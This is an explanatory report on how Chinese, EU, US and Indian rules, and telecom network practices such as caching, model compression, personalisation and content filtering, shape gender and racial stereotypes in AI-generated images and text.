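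The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) describes how to test a service. This national standard took effect on 1 November 2025. It is a recommended standard, not a law, but it supports the official registration of AI services. It lists 31 risks, including gender, ethnic and occupational discrimination. The test of generated content works as follows:

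1. The developer writes at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each type of discrimination, and updates them every month.
2. People check the model's outputs for a random sample of at least 1,000 questions, and software checks a sample of at least the same size.
3. In both checks, at least 90 per cent of the outputs must contain none of the 31 risks.

Because the pass rate combines all the risks, a model can do very badly on one of them and still pass. Suppose that a bank of 2,000 questions includes only the minimum of 50 on each of gender, ethnic and occupational discrimination. A model that failed all of these questions and no others would score about

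1 − (3 × 50 ÷ 2,000) = 92.5 per cent.

The test also misses stereotypes that appear only across many outputs. A single picture of a male engineer is not discriminatory, so a model could produce a thousand of them and pass every time. The test is better at catching a single text that says women are bad at engineering.

The rule on training data has the same limitation. Developers may not use a source if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or harmful, including discriminatory content. A collection of inoffensive photographs would pass even if none of them showed a female mechanic.

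Developers cannot pass by making the model avoid these subjects altogether. The model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of the questions sampled from a separate set of at least 500 harmless ones, which includes some on gender, ethnicity and occupation. It is less clear how strictly the authorities will apply the standard. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the English translation, doubts that the more demanding measures are enforceable while Chinese companies are competing intensely.

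### The European Union

Most duties under the AI Act depend on what a system is for. Systems that screen job applicants, for example, are "high-risk", and their developers will have to look for and correct biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. An image generator is not high-risk merely because someone can use it to generate pictures of engineers.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. A European Union amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of those duties were due to start. The National Law Review reports the new date for hiring systems, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the date for two new bans.

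| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Bans on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

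The two bans show that the Act can regulate generated pictures directly, but lawmakers limited them to sexual and intimate material. The ban on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people. Neither ban covers a stereotyped picture of a fictional nurse.

The amendment also makes it easier to look for bias. European data protection law normally restricts the use of sensitive personal data, including data on racial or ethnic origin. *Article 4a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) allows developers and users of any AI system or model to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct biases likely to harm people's safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must first establish that other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough. They must then control access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the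 bias.

This permission probably matters more for training data than for audits of generated pictures, because labelling the perceived race of people in training photographs reveals information about real people, while the people in generated pictures are invented. The provision creates no obligation to look for bias in systems that are not high-risk.

#### General-purpose models

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission's guidelines include both language models and large text-to-image models in this category. Developers must document their training data, including any methods they used to detect identifiable biases in it, but the Act sets no limit on how biased a model's outputs may be.

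A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, helps developers show that they comply. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code mentions discrimination among other risks that a developer might identify. A developer can therefore follow the code without measuring who appears in its model's pictures.

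### American rules against "woke AI"

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump's executive order of 23 July, criticizes manipulated racial and sexual representation. It cites an image model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, apparently Google's Gemini. Its requirements are much narrower, covering only large language models that federal agencies buy, and the order accepts that the government should hesitate to regulate what private companies sell to one another.

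Agencies may buy only models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accurate answers to requests for factual information. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers to build in partisan or ideological judgments intentionally, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency applied these principles to an image generator, their effect on a diversity correction would depend on how the developer made it:

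- A user who asks for two male and two female engineers has requested the mix, so the neutrality principle allows it.
- A hidden instruction to vary everyone's race and gender is the most likely to break the rule, given the order's complaint about representation.
- The same instruction would be easier to defend if the developer published it, because the order lets suppliers comply with the neutrality principle through disclosure.
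- An all-male default that the model learned from its training data is not an intentional judgment, so the neutrality principle does not clearly cover it.

The order therefore puts more pressure on developers who correct a stereotype than on those who leave it alone. But its emphasis on accuracy can also favour correction, since a correction can bring the mix of people depicted closer to the real workforce.

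#### How agencies apply the order

In December 2025, Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office, told agencies how to apply the order. His guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out the order's example of diversity, equity and inclusion as an "ideological dogma". Agencies had to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. They may ask suppliers for a model's hidden instructions and the results of bias tests. For image and voice generators, they should use the guidance "where practicable" when deciding what documents to request. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

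Hickok (2026) objects that the guidance lets suppliers evaluate their own models. This is a serious weakness because a supplier can choose the test prompts, and small changes in wording can reverse an image model's default.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) includes a standard contract clause that can both discourage and require corrections of bias. The clause demands ideological neutrality, but it also requires suppliers to test for "demographic" bias and fix any serious bias that the government identifies. Because it covers AI systems in general, a supplier whose image generator drew only male engineers might have to correct the model without appearing to promote an ideology. The clause recommends testing with pairs of prompts, which could miss an all-male default.

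The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages many federal contracts, has rewritten its contract clause twice. Its March 2026 draft named diversity, equity and inclusion as a prohibited dogma. The June draft dropped that example, but Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) point out in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that it made the duty stricter. Suppliers now had to "ensure" neutrality instead of making commercial efforts towards it.

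The final GSA clause took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that it drops the ban on embedding ideological judgments and most of the language about "unbiased AI principles". Suppliers must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a language model accurate and objective when a user asks for facts. But the government may still test the model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend its use at any time. A hidden diversity instruction therefore remains risky for a supplier, especially since the softer clause does not repeal the executive order.

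### State laws and NIST's guidance

American state laws on AI discrimination also focus mainly on decisions, but they differ on whether intent matters. Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in recruitment, hiring or promotion. A Texas law that took effect at the same time bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and an unequal effect alone does not prove intent. An unintended stereotype would therefore be easier to challenge in Illinois, but only if it affected how an employer treated people.

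The clearest official American description of the problem is in voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. NIST published its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* in July 2024 as a companion to its framework for managing AI risks. The profile lists "harmful bias and homogenization" among 12 risks and gives the example of image models that show too few women and members of racial minorities as chief executives, doctors, lawyers and judges. It uses "homogenization" in the looser sense of any unwanted uniformity in a model's outputs.

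The profile suggests measuring stereotypes with benchmarks such as BBQ, but it sets no pass mark and does not specify whether generated content should show an even split or match workforce figures. A contract can make voluntary guidance binding. The Department of Energy, for instance, requires the AI systems it buys to comply with guidance from NIST's wider risk framework.

### A job advertisement with only male engineers

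Suppose a software company asks an image generator for four pictures of "a software engineer", gets four men and uses them all in a job advertisement. A generator that matched the gender mix of American software engineers would still produce four men about 40 per cent of the time, so the advertisement alone does not prove that the generator is biased.

The AI rules barely apply to this case. In China, each picture would probably pass the content test. In the European Union, software that targets job advertisements at particular people will count as high-risk from December 2027, so the company would have duties if it used AI to show this advertisement mainly to men, but not because of the picture itself. The American purchasing rules do not apply to a private company choosing its own software.

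Older laws are more relevant because they apply no matter how a company made its pictures. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act bans job advertisements that indicate a preference based on sex. US housing law has a similar ban, and in *Ragin v. New York Times* (1991) an appeals court accepted that pictures alone could break it. The plaintiffs complained that property advertisements published over 20 years had used thousands of models, almost none of them Black. The court asked whether an ordinary reader would see a racial preference.

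By analogy, an employer that showed only men in its advertisements for years would be in a weaker position than one that once published four pictures beside an invitation for everyone to apply. But the case concerned photographs and housing, so a court might treat generated pictures in a job advertisement differently.

European law is clearest when an employer states a preference openly. In the *Feryn* case (2008), the EU's Court of Justice held that an employer discriminated by publicly saying it would not hire people of a certain ethnic origin, even though no rejected applicant had come forward. Four pictures of men are much weaker evidence of a hiring policy than a public statement like that.

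Advertising rules can apply to the depiction itself. China's Advertising Law bans advertisements that contain gender discrimination. Britain's advertising code has banned harmful gender stereotypes since 2019, when the regulator ruled against a Volkswagen advertisement that showed men having adventures and a woman sitting beside a pram. An advertisement showing male engineers and female receptionists would resemble the Volkswagen advertisement more closely than one showing four male engineers.

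The company can avoid most of these problems by asking for two women and two men. Even the American neutrality principle would allow that correction, because the user requested it.

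## Why does this matter when a network operator supplies generated content?

A phone or internet company can run a model that generates text and pictures when subscribers request them. The model may run in a large data centre or at the "edge" of the network, on smaller computers close to users. Operators also generate content that nobody has requested, such as marketing messages and pictures for individual customers. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecoms, describes this use in *Potential requirements and methodology for deploying and assessing generative AI models* (2025). A European operator reported a conversion rate above 10 per cent in a pilot project.

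The models have the same stereotypes on a network as anywhere else, but the network adds a large audience and layers of software between the model and the subscriber. These layers may store pictures, compress models, tailor content or block it. Some of them clearly change what people receive, but the engineers who build them mostly measure speed, cost and picture quality rather than who appears in the pictures.

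### Fair content and fair access

Fair content concerns who appears in the output and how the model portrays them, while fair access concerns who can use the service, at what speed and price, and in which languages. In *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard*, Agarwal, Kumar and Nene (2025) worry mainly about access in future 6G networks. Biased software could, for example, give some places or types of device a smaller share of the network's capacity.

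A network operator can achieve fair access to a model without fair output, or the reverse. For example, it could give every village a fast, cheap connection to a model that always draws engineers as men, or sell a model with balanced output at a price few people can afford.

The two problems overlap when a model works less well for some people's requests. *Back to the Communities* (2025) describes workshops in which people from minoritised cultures needed more attempts than people from dominant cultures to get representative pictures, if they could get them at all. If a service charged for each picture, people who needed more attempts would also pay more. Hao and colleagues suggest checking for this by comparing how often a service completes different groups' requests, such as those for Western and non-Western clothing.

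### The TrustGAIN framework

Li, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy AI-Generative Content for Intelligent Network Service*, treat occupational, gender and racial stereotypes as a problem for the network as well as for the model's developer. Their framework, TrustGAIN, covers fairness alongside security and resistance to attacks. They argue that models learn biases from the large datasets that networks handle, and that networks then amplify those biases by spreading the output quickly. Faster delivery does expose more people to a stereotype, but it does not make the mix of people in the generated images more lopsided.

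TrustGAIN would address bias in three stages:

1. **Data.** Developers remove unfair examples, generate examples of under-represented groups, or alter the apparent race or age of people in existing pictures.
2. **Training.** Developers add fairness constraints to the model, or train it against a second network that penalises biased results.
3. **Filtering.** Software blocks biased or toxic content before it reaches subscribers.

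An operator that rents a finished model controls only the last of these remedies. An ordinary filter is poorly suited to a lopsided mix of outputs because, like China's content test, it checks each one separately.

The experiments did not test the fairness part of TrustGAIN, which remains a proposal. Li and colleagues describe them as detecting fake news, malicious code and unsafe reviews. Their detector rewrites a text in a neutral tone and measures how much emotional intensity this removes, assuming that machine-written text has less of it to begin with. The news test used 500 articles from a language model and 500 real ones, so it mainly shows whether the detector can recognise machine-written text.

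### One model for every subscriber

If an operator runs a single model, all its subscribers get that model's defaults, which can differ widely from those of other models. In Vandewiele and colleagues' tests, the share of men among hospital directors ranged from 17 to 100 per cent depending on the model.

Using several models would not always help, because many share some of the same defaults. In *BiasIG*'s results from five models for "an attractive person", 65 to 90 per cent of the people shown were women, 79 to 100 per cent were White, and at least 99 per cent were young.

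These differences and similarities between models are well established. The claim that network services would narrow the range of people the public sees is still conjecture, because it depends on which models subscribers would otherwise have used.

### Reusing stored pictures

Operators have a financial reason to reuse pictures. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *To Store or To Regenerate?*, analysed 2.07 billion requests to view existing pictures on an image-generation platform. Recreating the pictures from their prompts would have cost over 100 times as much as storing them.

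A store of results kept for reuse is called a cache. Cui, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Caching for Efficient Image Generation in Edge Computing*, built a system called CacheGenius that also uses stored pictures to answer new prompts. It scores how well the best stored picture fits the prompt and then does one of three things:

- Above 0.5, it returns the stored picture unchanged.
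- Between 0.4 and 0.5, which covers most requests, it adds noise to the stored picture and generates a new one from it.
- Below 0.4, it generates a picture from scratch.

CacheGenius was 41 per cent faster than ordinary generation with Stable Diffusion. Cui and colleagues tested picture quality and how well the pictures matched the prompts, but did not examine the gender or race of the people shown.

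Two features of the design could affect who appears. Half of the matching score comes from PickScore, the reward model that made pictures of women more sexualised in Abdel Magid and colleagues' experiment. When the cache is full, the system deletes the pictures that differ most from the average. If nearly all the stored pictures of engineers show men, a picture of a female engineer might be among the first deleted. Both effects are conjectures, and the second may be small because the system compares everything in the picture, not just the person's gender.

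#### One engineer for 10,000 requests

Suppose 10,000 subscribers ask for "an engineer" and the model draws a woman 20 per cent of the time. The table compares generating a new image for each request with several ways of using a cache.

| How the service answers | Average number of answers showing a woman | What subscribers receive |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh picture for each request | 2,000 | Usually 1,920 to 2,080 pictures of women |
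| One stored picture, generated at random | 2,000 | All men (80% chance) or all women (20% chance) |
| Ten stored pictures, generated at random and used equally | 2,000 | No women (11% chance) or at least 1,000 |
| One stored picture, chosen because it is typical | 0 | All men |
| Ten stored pictures, chosen to include five women and used equally | 5,000 | Half women |

Storing one random picture removes all the variety. Most of the time, 10,000 people will see the same man, and asking again will not show them that the model can also draw women. This does not increase the bias on average, because there is a one in five chance that everyone will see a woman. But if the operator stores the most typical picture instead, the cache amplifies the bias, from 20 per cent women to none.

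The last row shows that a cache could also make the output fairer. An operator that chooses the stored pictures can set the mix exactly, without retraining the model or relying on diversity instructions.

How much this matters depends on how often people make similar requests. *CHAI* (2026) reports that, in a test with long video prompts and a small cache, matching whole prompts found reusable content for only 14.7 per cent of requests. If one stored picture of a man answered that share of the 10,000 requests and the model generated new pictures for the rest, about 1,700 subscribers would still see a woman. Short prompts such as "an engineer" probably recur more often than long ones.

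#### Reusing unfinished pictures

A cache can also store a picture partway through generation. *Approximate Caching for Efficiently Serving Diffusion Models* (Agarwal, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) describes NIRVANA, a system that retrieves the unfinished picture from a similar earlier prompt and completes it for the new one. The more generation steps it skips, the less it can change the picture. In one example, it turned a brown horse white after skipping 10 steps, but not after 15.

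*Attacks on Approximate Caches in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) found that, in two image models, pictures built from the same stored state tended to be more similar in structure than pictures built from different ones, especially with FLUX. NIRVANA's developers acknowledge that reusing stored states can reduce variety over time and suggest generating some pictures from scratch.

Whether gender also carries over is less certain. Chakraborty and colleagues found that gender tends to persist after the first steps of generation, so a state stored while generating a male engineer might well produce another man. However, the structural comparison did not count men and women.

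Google's Gemini may also reuse generated pictures. *Back to the Communities* reports that Gemini gave suspiciously similar pictures to different users who entered similar prompts within a short time. The paper suggests caching as a possible cause, but this could not be confirmed from outside the company. It also suggests that a shared cache could spread the bias of one poor early picture to many users, which is a reasonable concern but was not demonstrated.

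### Compressed models at the edge

Computers at the edge of a network have limited processing power, so operators may prefer models that developers have made faster or smaller. Distillation can speed up an image model by training a new version to imitate the original in fewer steps. *BiasIG* compared Stable Diffusion XL with three distilled versions by measuring how closely the gender, race and age of the people in their images matched real statistics. The original scored 89.3 out of 100, and the faster versions scored 85.8 to 87.8. These gaps are modest, but they are larger than they look because scores cannot fall below 50.

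A common method for language models is quantisation, which stores the numbers inside a model less precisely. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) found that it tended to increase stereotypes slightly in generated answers, but the effect depended on the model. With one quantisation method, reducing each number to 4 bits raised Llama 3.1 8B's bias score on BBQ's ambiguous questions from 3.8 to 7.0, and reducing it to 3 bits raised the score to 13.0. Qwen2.5 14B's score fell from 2.2 to 1.6 at 4 bits and was 2.2 at 3 bits. The 3-bit setting also cut Llama's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 63 to 43 per cent, so an operator would have another reason to avoid it.

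A larger study, *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026), compared ten models with 50 compressed versions and found that compression did not shift bias in a consistent direction. Up to 21 per cent of responses switched between biased and unbiased, even when the overall score hardly changed. Within a single model, bias could increase by as much as 18.6 per cent for some groups while decreasing for others.

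These experiments show that compression can change a model's stereotypes, although none tested a model on an operator's network. An audit of the full model is therefore weak evidence about a compressed version, and operators need to test the version that subscribers use. If an operator used compressed models only in areas with poor connections, unequal access could also lead to unequal content, but this is conjecture.

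### Personalisation

An operator may know a subscriber's name, location and type of phone, and could use these details to guess the person's gender or ethnic group. Its marketing software might then show pictures of nurses to women and pictures of engineers to men. ITU describes personalised pictures as a business opportunity but does not report anyone using them this way.

Experiments support part of this mechanism. Language models recommended different salaries for equally qualified men and women, even when only a name indicated the candidate's gender. An operator's guesses about its subscribers might affect pictures in a similar way, but this is still conjecture.

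Personalisation would also make stereotypes harder to find, because each subscriber sees only their own version. To detect a difference, an auditor would need to compare accounts that differ only in the trait being tested.

### Filters that treat groups differently

Hao and colleagues tested a filter that would block the 5 per cent of pictures with the highest scores for sexual content. When the prompt did not mention gender, the filter would have blocked 4.8 per cent of pictures showing only women and 3.1 per cent of those showing only men. The cut-off score was only about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, so many of the blocked pictures may not have been explicit.

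The difference disappeared when prompts named a gender, with 3.6 per cent of pictures blocked for women and 3.7 per cent for men. For matched prompts, such as a female and a male doctor in an office, the filter would have blocked 2.4 per cent of the pictures of men and 1.2 per cent of those of women.

This experiment shows that a filter can treat groups unequally, but the effect on the overall mix would be tiny. If a model drew equal numbers of women and men, the higher rates would reduce women's share from 50 to

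0.952 ÷ (0.952 + 0.969) ≈ 49.6 per cent.

The more serious harm would be to people whose harmless requests keep failing. A network-wide filter could repeat the same mistakes for every subscriber, though the experiment used a research model from 2023 and isn't direct evidence about today's filters.

### India's fairness standard

The Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), part of India's Department of Telecommunications, has a standard for rating the fairness of AI systems. Agarwal, Kumar and Nene, two of whom work at TEC, describe its three steps:

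1. A questionnaire classifies the system's risk of bias as high, medium or low.
2. The assessor chooses measures of fairness and sets limits for them.
3. The assessor tests the system on different groups and scenarios.

The standard focuses on tabular data, such as a spreadsheet with a row for each customer, and on models trained with known correct answers. One of its measures is

statistical parity difference = rate of favourable outcomes for one group − rate for another.

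If an operator's software approved 60 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women for a phone on credit, the difference would be 0.10. The assessor combines several such measures into a bias index for each trait, such as gender, and then combines the indices:

fairness score = 1 − √(average of the squared bias indices).

With an index of 0.1 for gender and 0.3 for region, the score would be 1 − √0.05 ≈ 0.78, where 1 is the best possible.

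This works for decisions about customers but not for a request for "an engineer", which has no applicants and no favourable outcome. Agarwal, Kumar and Nene therefore proposed extending the standard to images, text and generative AI. For pictures, they suggest recording visible traits in a table and checking the balance of groups, much as image audits already do. For language models, they suggest comparing how generated text portrays different groups. But most of their advice on images concerns the datasets and recognition systems used to analyse pictures, and they do not say what mix of people a generator should produce.

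There is no clear sign that TEC has adopted the proposal. In January 2026, *Nishpaksh* (Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal, 2026), which shares an author with the proposal, presented software for carrying out the standard. The paper described the same three steps, but the software was designed for tabular data, and tests for images and text were still only planned.

Their demonstration also shows how much a fairness score depends on its baseline. They calculated the bias index as the distance from a supposedly fair model, but on all five measures they report, that model was further from equal treatment than the one they had trained to be racially biased. A model closer to equal treatment than the baseline would therefore have scored as biased.

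### What ITU recommends

ITU's report covers generative AI in telecom networks generally and is not binding. Its section on bias is mainly about synthetic data, artificial records that operators generate to protect customers' privacy or to train other models. Such data can reproduce the biases of the original records. ITU recommends diverse and representative training data, techniques to reduce bias, suitable quality measures, and user feedback.

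ITU also wants international standards bodies to develop ways to evaluate fairness, but it does not propose a test for stereotypes in generated pictures or text. The general benchmarks it lists mostly measure language skills and knowledge. An operator could follow its advice on synthetic data without ever counting who appears in the marketing pictures it sends to customers.
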